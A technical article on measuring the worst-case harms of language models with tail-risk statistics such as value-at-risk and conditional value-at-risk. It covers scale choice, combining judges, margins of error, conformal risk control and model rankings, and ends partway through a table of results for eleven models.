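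Human raters vary too. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) measured how closely the ratings of different demographic groups followed experts' judgments of a violation's severity. Among ethnic groups, Latinx raters followed the experts' judgments least closely for sexual content, and East Asian raters did so for violent content. Some of this may be reasonable disagreement with the experts' guidelines, so an average over raters depends on who the raters are.

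Scoring severity by a measured quantity such as output length avoids most disputes about judgment, but a cap on that quantity can hide the tail. Eshra and colleagues stopped open-weight models at 20,003 tokens, so an answer that would have ended soon afterwards gets the same score as one that would never have ended.

### The scale of the score

An order-preserving change of scale keeps the ranking of all answers but changes the distances between them. VaR changes in the same way as the individual scores, so if the 95% quantile is 0.9, the 95% quantile of the squared scores is 0.81. CVaR averages the scores in the tail, so it depends on the distances between them.

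Rescaling the severity scores can change which model appears to have the worse tail. For example, if one model's tail contains toxicity scores of 0.9 and 0.9 and another's contains 0.79 and 0.999, the averages are 0.900 and 0.895, so the first model looks slightly worse. Converting each score p to its logit, log[p/(1 − p)], a common way of spreading out probabilities near 0 and 1, changes the averages to 2.2 and 4.1, and the second model looks much worse. Rescaling can also change a ranking based on the mean of all scores, but the effect can be greater in the tail, where the logit stretches the scale most.

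In the results of Abhishek and colleagues, changing only the severity scale reverses the ranking of two models. They combine several harms into a score H between 0 and 1, then convert it to −log(1 − H), which spreads out scores crowded near 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a worse CVaR than Qwen3-235B on the first scale (0.971 against 0.967) and a better one on the second (3.87 against 3.90). These gaps are too small to show which model is safer.

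The conversion also introduces an arbitrary constant. The logarithm of zero is infinite, so Abhishek and colleagues add one millionth before taking the logarithm. A harm with the maximum score of 1 then contributes 13.8 to the total, but it would contribute 20.7 if the constant were one billionth. A few answers with the maximum score could dominate a CVaR, and their weight would depend on the choice of constant.

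The tail index depends on scale even more directly. Let X be a score with an exponential tail, so that P(X > x) = e^(−x) and the tail index is zero. If Y = e^X, then

P(Y > y) = P(X > log y) = 1/y,

which is a power law with an index of 1. If X is the logit of a toxicity score, then Y is the odds, p/(1 − p). The probability p itself has an upper limit of 1, and its index is −1. The same answers thus have an index of −1, 0 or 1, depending on whether the evaluator records probabilities, logits or odds. Multiplying all scores by a positive constant or adding a constant leaves the index unchanged.

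Milder changes of scale can mislead in practice even when they should make no difference in theory. Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, studied the heights of waves in the North Sea. Engineers may also care about the square of the height, because the drag on an offshore structure is proportional to it. The estimated tail index was −0.12 for the height and 0.11 for its square, which implies, impossibly, that height has an upper limit and its square has none. In theory, squaring leaves a negative index unchanged, but no finite set of records reaches far enough into the tail for the theory to hold exactly. The estimated once-in-a-century wave was 14.7 metres on one scale and 16.3 on the other. Zhou's estimates of the tail index for toxicity moved further, from about 0.9–1.2 to roughly zero, after a change from probabilities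 to logits that corrected for the classifier's ceiling.

CVaR works best on a scale where equal steps mean equal amounts of harm. Money and time often come close. A judge's scores from 1 to 10 usually don't, because the step from 9 to 10 may represent far more harm than the step from 1 to 2. If nobody can justify treating the steps as equal, it is safer to report quantiles and the share of answers above a level that people recognise as severe.

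### Combining judges and harms

Evaluators often use several judges, and the rule for combining them helps determine the tail. Suppose three judges score an answer 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The mean is 0.37 and the maximum is 0.9. Abhishek and colleagues use a compromise called *log-sum-exp*:

τ log[(e^(X₁/τ) + e^(X₂/τ) + e^(X₃/τ))/3].

The result approaches the maximum as τ approaches zero and approaches the mean as τ grows. With their setting of τ = 0.2, the result is 0.69 for these three scores.

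A rule closer to the maximum catches more failures but produces more false alarms. Suppose each of three judges detects 70% of severe answers, wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and errs independently of the others. If one flag is enough, the panel detects 97% of severe answers and wrongly flags about 3% of harmless ones, which could fill more than half of the worst 5%. Requiring two flags lowers detection to 78% and false alarms to 0.03%.

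Real judges do not err independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The effective number of independent judges is

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ],

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. This is the same relationship that Ross and colleagues used for the shared errors of trading models. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the effective number is 2.2, and no number of similar judges would raise it above 2.6.

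All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time. Kohli tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, but they recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

The test deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, and it counted a judge as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. Error rates on obvious safety failures may be much lower. The correlation is still a serious problem for tail metrics, because no averaging rule removes false alarms that the judges share, and these false alarms end up in the tail.

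Abhishek and colleagues used three judges, and removing any one of them barely changed the order of the models. This suggests that the order doesn't depend much on any one judge's quirks, but the check cannot detect errors that all three share. Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models tested.

Combining different harms raises a separate question: whether several mild harms equal one severe harm. Abhishek and colleagues use the product rule

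H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄),

where the h's are the scores for the four harms. Four scores of 0.3 give 0.76, although their mean and maximum are both 0.3. This makes sense if the answer contains four separate faults. If the judges have described one fault under four headings, the rule counts it four times.

The four scores tended to rise together across all prompts, but the correlation was much weaker among the worst 5%. Abhishek and colleagues take this drop as support for the rule, but the support is weak because they selected those prompts for a high combined score. Such a selection tends to lower the correlation by itself, since a prompt can qualify with one very high score and three moderate ones.

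### Fixing the choices in advance

An evaluator who tries several of the many reasonable options and reports the most striking result can easily mislead readers, even unintentionally. Zhou recommends fixing the scale, the sample size and the threshold before collecting the main data. Zhou changed both the scale and the main threshold during the study after problems appeared, and warns that similar changes could manufacture a positive result elsewhere. A practical order of work follows.

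1. Decide whether the tail consists of single answers, averages for each prompt or the worst of several attempts. Record the sampling settings and any limit on length.
2. State which population the prompts represent, and set the weights for categories and paraphrases.
3. Test the scorer on labelled examples, including harmless answers that contain swearing, quotations, code or references to minority groups. Sarmah, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric*, also advise using labelled examples to set any cut-off, and then checking it on examples held back for the purpose.
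4. Run a small pilot on separate prompts, correct any faults, and then fix the scale, the rule for combining scores and the level of CVaR.
5. Run the full test and read the worst answers from every model, without knowing which model wrote them. Correct the scores by the same written rules for all models, and publish the results before and after correction.

In a test of 1,000 answers, a harmless answer with a false score of 100 adds only 0.1 to the mean but can add 2 to CVaR at 0.95. Correcting that score moves the next-worst answer into the tail, so the reader must keep going until they have checked the scores of all 50 worst answers.

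## Computing conditional value-at-risk and its margin of error

Once the evaluator has checked the scores, computing CVaR takes only sorting and averaging. It is harder to judge how far the result may be from the value that an unlimited number of answers would give. CVaR uses only a small part of the data, so its margin of error is much larger than the mean's.

### Two formulas for the same number

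Let β be the level, such as 0.95, and let q(u) be the quantile of the scores at level u, so that q(β) is VaR. CVaR is the average of the quantiles from β up to 1:

CVaR = [1/(1 − β)] ∫ q(u) du, with u running from β to 1.

For a list of n scores, conditional value-at-risk at level β is the average of the worst (1 − β)n scores. Suppose ten answers score 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9, and β is 0.75.

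1. The tail contains 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 answers.
2. Counting from the worst, these are the 9, the 6 and half of the 4.
3. Their sum is 9 + 6 + 2 = 17, and 17/2.5 = 6.8.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced a method that finds VaR and CVaR together by minimising a single expression:

CVaR = the minimum over c of c + E[(S − c)₊]/(1 − β).

Here S is the score, and (S − c)₊ is how far it exceeds c, or zero if it doesn't. For the ten answers, c = 3 gives 3 + 1.0/0.25 = 7.0, c = 4 gives 4 + 0.7/0.25 = 6.8, and c = 6 gives 6 + 0.3/0.25 = 7.2. The minimum is 6.8, at c = 4, which is the VaR.

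Raising c by a small amount adds that amount to the expression but reduces the average excess in proportion to the share of scores above c. The reduction outweighs the increase as long as more than 1 − β of the scores lie above c, so the expression falls until c reaches VaR. For any fixed c, the expression is an ordinary average over all the answers, which makes it much easier to optimise than a tail average.

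### Tied scores

*On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) shows that the two formulas agree for every distribution with a finite mean. For model B above, the minimisation formula with c = 0 gives 0 + 2/0.05 = 40, while the shorthand "average of all scores at or above VaR" gives 2.

This mistake is easy to make in code, where one line can select the scores at or above the 95% quantile and average them. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) also uses this shorthand to define CVaR at first, then gives the minimisation formula as the more general version. A safe method is to find VaR, average the excesses over it across *all* the answers, divide the result by 1 − β and add VaR. Model B is a good test case because correct code returns 40 for it.

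### Coherence

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, stated below for severity scores.

- *Monotonicity*: if no score in one set is worse than its counterpart in another, the first set has no higher risk.
- *Translation invariance*: adding a constant to every score adds the same constant to the risk.
- *Positive homogeneity*: doubling every score doubles the risk.
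- *Subadditivity*: the risk of a total is no greater than the sum of the risks of its parts.

VaR can fail the last of these. Acerbi and Tasche illustrate the problem with two risky bonds that never default together, and the same arithmetic applies to a language model. Suppose an assistant leaks private data in 3% of its answers and gives dangerous advice in another 3%, and each fault scores 100. Two teams that each checked for one fault would both find a VaR of 0 at the 0.95 level, but VaR for the total score is 100 because 6% of answers have one fault or the other.

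CVaR is 60 for each fault and 100 for the total, which is less than 60 + 60. The shorthand from the previous section gives 3 for each fault and 100 for the total, so it fails here as badly as VaR does.

CVaR is always subadditive. Among the 5% of answers with the worst total scores, the average leak score cannot exceed the average over the 5% with the worst leaks, and the same is true of advice. The average total among those answers, which is the CVaR of the total, therefore cannot exceed the sum of the two CVaRs. So an evaluator who sets a CVaR limit for each harm has also limited the CVaR of the total.

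Subadditivity applies to adding several scores for the same answer, so pooling different prompts can still give a CVaR higher than the average of their separate CVaRs. Suppose half the prompts in a test always get a score of 0, and 10% of the answers to the other half score 100. The separate CVaRs at 0.95 are 0 and 100, which average 50. The CVaR of the whole test is 100, because the answers that score 100 make up 5% of all the answers.

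### Two objections from finance

One objection to CVaR is its sensitivity to outliers. If the worst of 1,000 answers scores 10,000 instead of 100, CVaR at 0.95 rises by 9,900/50 = 198, while VaR stays the same. Defenders reply that a tail measure should respond to the size of the worst losses, but this justifies the increase only if the extreme score is correct. A scale with an upper limit reduces the effect of incorrect scores.

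The other objection is that CVaR is not *elicitable*. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, call a quantity elicitable if there is a penalty whose expected value is lowest only for the correct forecast. Squared error is such a penalty for the mean, so we can compare two people's forecasts of a mean by adding up their squared errors. No such penalty exists for CVaR alone, as Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015) discuss in their review of the result, *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*.

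Model B and a model that scores 40 on every answer both have a CVaR of 40 at the 0.95 level. If a suitable penalty existed, 40 would be the best forecast for each model. It would also be the best forecast for a service that sends half its queries to each, because the service's expected penalty is the average of the two models' expected penalties. But the worst 5% of the service's answers consist of 1% that score 100 and 4% that score 40, so its CVaR is 52 and no suitable penalty can exist.

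Fissler and Ziegel proved that a penalty does exist for forecasts of VaR and CVaR *together*. The minimisation formula leads to one. If someone forecasts a VaR of v and a positive CVaR of e, and the actual score is s, let the penalty be

[v + (s − v)₊/(1 − β)]/e + log e.

For any e, the best v is the true VaR, which makes the expected value of the bracket equal to the true CVaR. The expected penalty is then CVaR/e + log e, which is lowest when e equals CVaR. Fissler and colleagues propose comparing forecasters by their average penalties and testing whether the difference could be due to chance. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out that this comparison requires forecasts of both VaR and CVaR.

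This objection matters little for an ordinary evaluation, which calculates CVaR from scored answers and involves no forecast. It would matter to a company choosing between two methods of predicting its chatbot's tail risk over the next month.

### The standard error

If the n answers are independent, the variance of the estimated CVaR in large samples is approximately

Var[(S − VaR)₊] / [(1 − β)² n].

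An equivalent form separates two sources of error:

[variance of the scores in the tail + β (CVaR − VaR)²] / [(1 − β) n].

The margin of error depends on the variance of the tail scores, because the estimate averages only (1 − β)n of them, and on chance variation in how many bad answers the sample contains.

The standard error of CVaR is s/((1 − β)√n), where s is the standard deviation of the scores after every score below VaR is raised to VaR. For the ten answers above, the adjusted scores are eight 4s, a 6 and a 9, with a standard deviation of 1.64. The CVaR is 6.8, and its standard error is 1.64/(0.25 × √10) = 2.1. Ten answers are far too few for the approximation to be reliable, but the steps are the same for a thousand.

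Suppose severity scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. At level 0.95, the scores in the tail have a variance of 1 and exceed VaR by 1 on average, so the variance of the CVaR estimate is (1 + 0.95)/(0.05n) = 39/n. The variance of the sample mean is 1/n. With 901 prompts, the number Abhishek and colleagues used, the standard errors are about 0.21 for CVaR and 0.03 for the mean. An evaluator would need about 35,000 prompts to estimate CVaR as precisely as 901 prompts estimate the mean. The difference is smaller in relative terms because the true CVaR is 4.0, which makes the standard errors about 5% of the CVaR and 3% of the mean.

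In *Variance of the CTE Estimator*, Manistre and Hancock (2005) developed a simple large-sample formula of this kind for insurers and found that it also worked well in finite samples. But Manistre (2008) warns in *Summary of ERM paper* that no set of formulas will work in all circumstances, because the error depends on the sample size, the distribution and the method of estimation.

Irregularities near VaR are a minor problem when estimating CVaR. Zwingmann and Holzmann (2016), in *Asymptotics for the expected shortfall*, proved that the CVaR estimate is approximately normally distributed in large samples even when few scores fall near VaR. In one of their examples, halving the error takes 64 times as much data for VaR but four times as much for CVaR, though the normal approximation for CVaR needed quite large samples.

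Their proof requires that no ties occur at VaR, a condition that scorers with only a few levels often violate. Suppose exactly 5% of a model's answers fail and score 100, and the rest score 0, so the true CVaR at 0.95 is 100. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the tail contains 50, so 45 failures give an estimate of 90, while 55 failures still give 100. The estimate can therefore be too low but never too high, and it averages about 94.5.

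A weaker version of this bias affects CVaR estimates in general. The minimisation formula uses the c that gives the lowest value for the sample. Using the true VaR as c would give the correct CVaR on average, so the minimum is slightly too low on average. In one of Zwingmann and Holzmann's simulations, which averaged the worst 20% of only 100 observations, the bias was about 2% of the true value.

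### The bootstrap

The *bootstrap* estimates the margin of error by simulation instead of a formula. The evaluator draws n scores at random from the original n, allowing repeats, and calculates the CVaR of the new list. After a few thousand repetitions, the standard deviation of the results estimates the standard error, and the range of the middle 95% is a rough 95% confidence interval. If the test includes several answers or paraphrases for each prompt, the evaluator should draw whole prompts with all their answers, because answers to the same prompt are not independent.

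The bootstrap can fail for a quantile when few scores fall near it. Zwingmann and Holzmann's simulations suggest that it still works for CVaR in such cases.

The bootstrap interval cannot account for failures that the test missed. If all 1,000 answers score 0, every simulated list is all zeros and the interval runs from 0 to 0. But a true failure rate of up to about 0.3% is consistent with that result at 95% confidence. If those failures scored 100, CVaR at 0.95 could be as high as 0.3 × 100/5 = 6.

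### Heavy tails

The standard error formula assumes that the scores have finite variance. This always holds for a scale with an upper limit, such as a toxicity probability or a judge's score from 1 to 10. It may not hold for uncapped quantities such as money. Necir, Rassoul and Zitikis (2010) point out that the usual normal approximation for CVaR does not apply when the variance is infinite.

The tail index determines where the formula stops working. Suppose the excesses over VaR average 1 and follow the generalized Pareto distribution, a standard family of tails with one for every value of ξ. The formula then gives these results at level 0.95.

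| Tail index ξ | n × variance of estimated CVaR | Standard error with 901 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 29 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 39 | 0.21 |
| 0.25 | 59 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | 119 | 0.36 |
| 0.45 | 219 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 or more | Infinite | None |

When ξ is at least 0.5 but less than 1, CVaR is finite but its estimate has infinite variance. When ξ is 1 or more, the average excess and CVaR are both infinite. The software gives no warning in either case, because any finite list of scores has a finite average and standard deviation. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) states that for heavy-tailed losses and high quantiles, the error in VaR is typically much smaller than the error in CVaR. An evaluator who suspects a very heavy tail may therefore do better to report quantiles.

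Mulumudi and colleagues analysed how quickly the error shrinks when the variance may be infinite. They assume that the average of S^(1+λ) is finite for some λ between 0 and 1. The error then shrinks in proportion to n^(−λ/(1+λ)). For a power-law tail, the exponent is close to −(1 − ξ), so with ξ = 0.75, halving the error takes about 16 times as many answers, compared with four times as many when the variance is finite. They also prove that no procedure for choosing among models by CVaR can improve on this rate without stronger assumptions.

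Their bounds show how the error depends on the tail but are too loose to serve as margins of error. For the exponential scores above, with 901 prompts and 95% confidence, the bound is 3.6, nearly as large as the CVaR, while the ordinary formula gives about 0.4.

The bound for the ordinary estimate also seems to be wrong at high confidence. Suppose one answer in 100,000 scores 1,000 and all others score 0, so the true CVaR at 0.95 is 0.2. A test of 1,000 answers has about a 1% chance of including a failure, in which case the estimate is at least 20 and the error at least 19.8. Under the bound, an error above 9.8 should have at most a 0.5% chance.

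Mulumudi and colleagues propose a more robust estimate for use when some scores may be corrupted. Their method splits the answers into blocks and caps the largest losses. For each candidate value of c, it calculates the expression being minimised in every block and takes the median. The estimate is the lowest of these medians. A few corrupted blocks cannot move the median far, but the corruption leaves some error that more data will not remove.

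The method's drawback for safety evaluation is that a single disastrous answer in 1,000 falls in only one block and barely changes the median. Robust estimates are therefore more useful for detecting scoring errors than for replacing the ordinary CVaR. A large gap between the robust and ordinary estimates is a reason to read the worst answers.

Another approach is to fit a curve to the tail and calculate CVaR from the curve. Let u be a high threshold at or below VaR, and let σ be the scale of the generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the excesses over u. Then, for ξ below 1,

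CVaR = VaR + [σ + ξ(VaR − u)]/(1 − ξ).

With u = VaR = 50, σ = 5 and ξ = 0.5, CVaR is 60, as for model C above. If the estimate of ξ were 0.7, CVaR would be about 67, and at 0.9 it would be 100. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) corrects two biases in this method and derives confidence intervals. In simulations with heavy tails, the corrected estimate could be much more accurate than the sample average. The paper's theory does not cover light tails.

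### Upper limits with a guarantee

Developers often need to know that CVaR is below some limit more than they need to know its exact value. Several methods give an upper bound on CVaR that holds with a stated probability, whatever the shape of the distribution.

Prompt Risk Control, a 2023 method by Zollo and colleagues for choosing a model's instructions, was an early version for language models. It draws a curve that lies above the true quantiles at every level at once with, say, 95% confidence. Averaging the curve over the levels from β to 1 gives an upper limit on CVaR. In their example, an organisation combines five instructions with five sample exchanges to make 25 combinations. The method keeps every combination whose limit meets the target, and the organisation can then choose the most helpful one.

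The guarantee requires scores with a known maximum and test queries drawn independently from the population that the model will serve. Zollo and colleagues extended some of their bounds to cases where the test queries come from a different population.

A curve that holds at every level can be very loose in the tail. The simplest version uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality and shifts every quantile level by √[log(2/δ)/(2n)], where δ is the permitted chance of error. For 1,000 answers and δ = 0.05, the shift is 0.043, so the curve equals the maximum possible score at all levels above 0.957. Even if all 1,000 answers had a toxicity of 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, the upper limit on CVaR at 0.95 would be 0.86. Such a result is consistent with at most about 0.3% of answers having nonzero toxicity, which would allow a CVaR of only 0.06. Zollo and colleagues also use Berk–Jones curves, which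 are tighter at the extremes.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this caution by calculating a bound for CVaR alone. Its method also reduces the cost of human ratings by using them only to calibrate an automated scorer, which then filters the model's answers.

1. The developer samples several answers to each of n prompts. People and the automated scorer both rate every answer.
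2. For each possible cut-off, the developer discards the answers whose automated score is too high. The prompt's severity is the worst *human* rating among the remaining answers, or 0 if none remain.
3. The developer calculates the CVaR of these severities and adds 1.645 standard errors to get an upper limit with 95% confidence.
4. The developer selects the highest cut-off for which that limit, and the limits for all lower cut-offs, meet the target.

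For example, if a cut-off gives an estimated CVaR of 0.22 with a standard error of 0.01, the upper limit is about 0.236, which meets a target of 0.25 but not one of 0.23. The guarantee holds however poorly the automated scores match the human ones, because the calculation uses human ratings of severity. But with a poor match, the filter has to reject many harmless answers to catch the harmful ones.

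Chen and colleagues' theorem relies on the normal approximation, so it proves the guarantee only in the limit as n grows, although they describe the guarantee as holding for finite samples. The theorem also assumes bounded scores without ties and new prompts from the same population as the calibration prompts. The proof assumes that the model declines to respond when no answer passes. In the proposed use, the system instead keeps sampling until an answer passes, and the proof counts these extra answers as zero harm even though they could be harmful.

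The experiment used 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that can lead models to write toxic text. Chen and colleagues sampled 40 answers to each prompt from Llama 2 7B and kept up to 32 after filtering for quality and variety. They set the cut-off on 60% of the prompts and tested it on the rest, using CVaR levels of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 and targets from 0.15 to 0.35. Their limit and two limits based on quantile curves all kept CVaR below the target on average. Their limit came closest to the target and needed the fewest samples per accepted answer, and its advantage was larger at higher CVaR levels.

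The "human" scores for these answers came from the toxicity classifier Detoxify, not from people, and the automated scores came from copies of Detoxify retrained on skewed data. The rank correlation between the two kinds of score was between 0.57 and 0.78, and the filter was more efficient when the correlation was higher. The experiment is good evidence that the statistics work when the reference scores are consistent, but it does not test the method on real disagreements between people and machines. Human ratings would also be expensive to collect, because calibration on 6,000 prompts with up to 32 answers each could require 192,000 of them.

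The remaining problem is that users and attackers change their behaviour after release. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, adjust the cut-off after every answer. They calculate c + (s − c)₊/(1 − β), where s is the latest score and c is the current estimate of VaR. They tighten the cut-off if the result is above the target and relax it if the result is below. They also update c as scores arrive. CVaR over T rounds then exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by √T, even if an adversary chooses the queries.

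They tested the method on Llama 3.2-3B with a CVaR target of 0.1 at level 0.85, again with Detoxify in place of human raters. CVaR stayed close to the target whether the share of toxic answers was stable, rose gradually or jumped. A fixed cut-off, calibrated on the first 1,000 samples, was much stricter than necessary. The guarantee they proved is far weaker than this performance, because with the theorem's constants it limits CVaR to 0.2, twice the target, only after about 20,000 rounds or more.

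The method needs a trustworthy score after every round, which is hard to get from people in a live service. Its guarantee also covers only the whole run, not each part of it. If 100,000 harmless answers were followed by 1,000 with the maximum toxicity of 1, CVaR at 0.85 over the whole run would be 0.066, below the target of 0.1.

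## Ranking models by their worst cases

An evaluator can rank models by CVaR, but the order may depend on the level. Model F, which scores 100 on 2% of its answers (higher is worse), beats model E, which scores 30 on 10%, at the 0.90 level but loses at 0.95. Second-order stochastic dominance avoids the choice of level by ranking one model above another only if it wins or ties at every level. Few pairs of real models meet this condition, so the tests in use relax it, and the relaxed versions give the worst cases less weight than their name suggests.

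### Dominance at every level

One model dominates another at *first order* if its VaR is no higher at any level. Everyone who wants lower severity should then prefer it, whatever their attitude to risk. *Second-order* dominance applies the same condition to CVaR, and every risk-averse person should prefer a model that meets it. First-order dominance implies second-order dominance because CVaR is an average of VaRs. CVaR at level zero is the mean, so a model with a higher mean severity than another cannot dominate it at either order.

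Model A always scores 2, while model B scores 100 on 2% of its answers and 0 on the rest. A dominates B at second order because B's CVaR is never below 2, which is A's CVaR at every level. Neither dominates at first order, because B has the lower VaR below level 0.98 and A has the lower VaR above it.

To check for second-order dominance in two samples of equal size, the evaluator sorts each model's scores from worst to best and keeps a running total. If one model's running total never exceeds the other's, that model dominates in the sample. Each running total starts with the model's single worst answer, so one bad answer in 1,000 can prevent dominance.

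### Allowing some violations

Nitsure and colleagues relax the condition with a *violation ratio*. Let T(p) be the average severity of the worst share p of answers, multiplied by p. F dominates E if T for F never exceeds T for E. The violation ratio measures how far F falls short of this:

∫ [T_F(p) − T_E(p)]₊² dp / ∫ [T_F(p) − T_E(p)]² dp, with p running from 0 to 1.

The ratio is 0 if F dominates E and 1 if E dominates F. In this example, T is higher for F only when p is below 6.7%. The numerator is 0.044 and the denominator is 0.955, so the ratio is 0.046. Nitsure and colleagues tried tolerances of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.4, and F would pass at all three, even though its CVaR at 0.95 is 40 and E's is 30.

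F passes because multiplying by p shrinks gaps deep in the tail. A 10-point difference over the worst 5% of answers changes T by only 0.5, while a 1-point difference in the mean changes it by 1. Tolerating violations also removes the guarantee about risk-averse people, since a sufficiently cautious person would still choose E.

A fixed tolerance may leave some pairs unranked, so Nitsure and colleagues prefer a *relative* test. They average each model's violation ratios against every other model and rank the models by that average, lowest first. The order of two models can therefore depend on which others are included. With only two models, the one with a ratio below 0.5 ranks first.

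One of their synthetic examples shows how much the relative test can differ from a ranking by worst cases. It compares two normal distributions of quality scores, where higher is better. One has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2. The more variable distribution ranks first, with a violation ratio of about 0.45. But its worst 5% of scores average −3.6, compared with −2.1 for the other, and its average is also lower when the worst share is widened to anything up to about 70%. CVaR is therefore a more direct measure for an evaluator who cares about the worst 5%.

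### From several metrics to one ranking

Most evaluations measure more than one quality. Nitsure and colleagues combine the metrics into a *portfolio*, a single score for each answer, and then rank the models in five steps.

1. Pool the answers of all models and replace each score on each metric with its percentile in the pool, so that higher is better.
2. Combine an answer's percentiles with a weighted geometric mean. With equal weights, percentiles of 0.9 and 0.4 give √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.
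3. Calculate the violation ratio for every pair of models, and average the ratios for each model.
4. Use 1,000 bootstrap samples to estimate the margin of error, and test every pair. To limit false positives, divide the permitted 5% error rate by the number of comparisons (a *Bonferroni correction*).
5. Rank the models by how many of these tests they win (a *Borda count*).

Percentiles put metrics with different units on one scale, but they discard the size of extreme scores. If the worst of 60,000 pooled answers became a thousand times worse, its percentile would stay the same. The portfolio's tail therefore shows how often a model's answers rank near the bottom, not how much harm they would do.

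Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024), in *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*, object that combining metrics into a single score ignores the dependence between them. This is only partly true of the portfolio, because an answer that fails on two metrics at once gets a lower score. But its formula doesn't adjust for how closely the metrics are related, so two near-duplicates both count in full. Rioux and colleagues keep the metrics separate. In their test, one model dominates another if the two models' answers can be paired so that the first model's answer is at least as good on every metric in every pair. This is a first-order condition, so it gives no special weight to the tail.

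The significance tests may also contain an error. The bootstrap standard deviation of a violation ratio already shrinks as the sample grows, but the algorithm Nitsure and colleagues printed divides it by √n again. With 5,000 prompts, this would make the margins of error about 70 times too narrow, and nearly every difference would appear significant. If their code does the same, the rankings are still usable as estimates, but the stated confidence levels are unreliable.

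### What the Flan-T5 result shows

Nitsure and colleagues' best-known result comes from Mix-Instruct, a dataset of instructions with reference answers. They compared 12 early chatbots and other language models on 5,000 test items, using eight automatic metrics such as word overlap with the reference. They also used ChatGPT's preferences between pairs of answers in place of human judgment. Flan-T5, a Google model, changed position between the rankings more than most of the other models.

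| Ranking method | Flan-T5's place among 12 |
|---|---|
| Mean win rate, portfolio | 6 |
| Mean win rate, separate metrics combined | 5 |
| First-order test, portfolio | 11 |
| First-order test, separate metrics combined | 8 |
| First-order test, ChatGPT scores | 12 |
| Second-order test, portfolio | 12 |
| Second-order test, separate metrics combined | 12 |
| Second-order test, ChatGPT scores | 11 |

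A win rate ignores the size of every difference between models, including those outside the tail. A model that beats a rival by 1 point on nine prompts and loses by 100 on the tenth has a win rate of 90%, although its mean score is 9.1 points lower. Nitsure and colleagues conclude that the mean win rate overrates risky models because it ignores the tail, but comparing plain means would already reveal the problem. No ranking in their tables is labeled as using the plain mean.

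This is uncertain because the paper's appendix defines the win rate in two ways. The first counts how many rivals have a lower average score, which for a single portfolio score would rank models in the same order as the mean. The second counts the prompts on which a model does at least as well as all its rivals. The main text describes the measure as counting only wins and ignoring how bad the losses are, which fits the second version better. If the paper used the first version, the result would be a real contrast between the mean and the tail.

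The first-order results are further evidence that the tail was not the main reason Flan-T5 ranked low. A first-order test compares the whole range of quantiles, and on the portfolio it ranked Flan-T5 eleventh. The first-order and second-order portfolio rankings ordered only four of the 66 pairs of models differently. The win rate and the second-order ranking differed on 13 pairs, ten of which involved Flan-T5 or another weak model, StableLM. The experiment is good evidence against relying on win rates, but it provides little evidence on whether CVaR improves on the mean.

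The second experiment measured toxicity in five models: three sizes of Llama 2, MPT-30B and Falcon-40B. Each model wrote ten completions to each of about 20,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, half of them toxic. Perspective, an automated service for detecting abusive language, scored each completion on six metrics. Over all the prompts, the first-order and second-order tests gave the same ranking.

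The choice of text to score mattered much more. On toxic prompts, the second-order test ranked MPT-30B first and Llama 2 70B fourth when only the completion was scored. Scoring the prompt and completion together swapped their ranks.

In the toxicity study, Zhou scored completions from four models by how improbable their tokens were. The mean and CVaR at 0.9 of these scores ranked the models in the same order.

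### SHARP's rankings

SHARP, the January 2026 study by Abhishek and colleagues, is a more direct test because it reports both the mean and CVaR for 11 models on the same 901 prompts. The last column below shows the share of each model's total severity that comes from its worst 5% of prompts, calculated as 0.05 × CVaR / mean.

| Model | Mean | CVaR at 0.95 (95% interval) | Share from worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
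| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 (1.31 to 2.00) | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 (3.15 to 3.83) | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 (3.30 to 4.25) | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 3.87 (3.48 to 4.27) | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.59 | 3.90 (3.34 to 4.67) | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 (4.07 to 4.94) | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.21 | 5.29 (4.95 to 5.61) | 22% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 (5.11 to 6.49) | 22% |
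| Mistral Large | 1.32 | 5.99 (5.28 to 6.88) | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.97 | 7.93 (6.65 to 9.33) | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 (6.89 to 10.17) | 19% |

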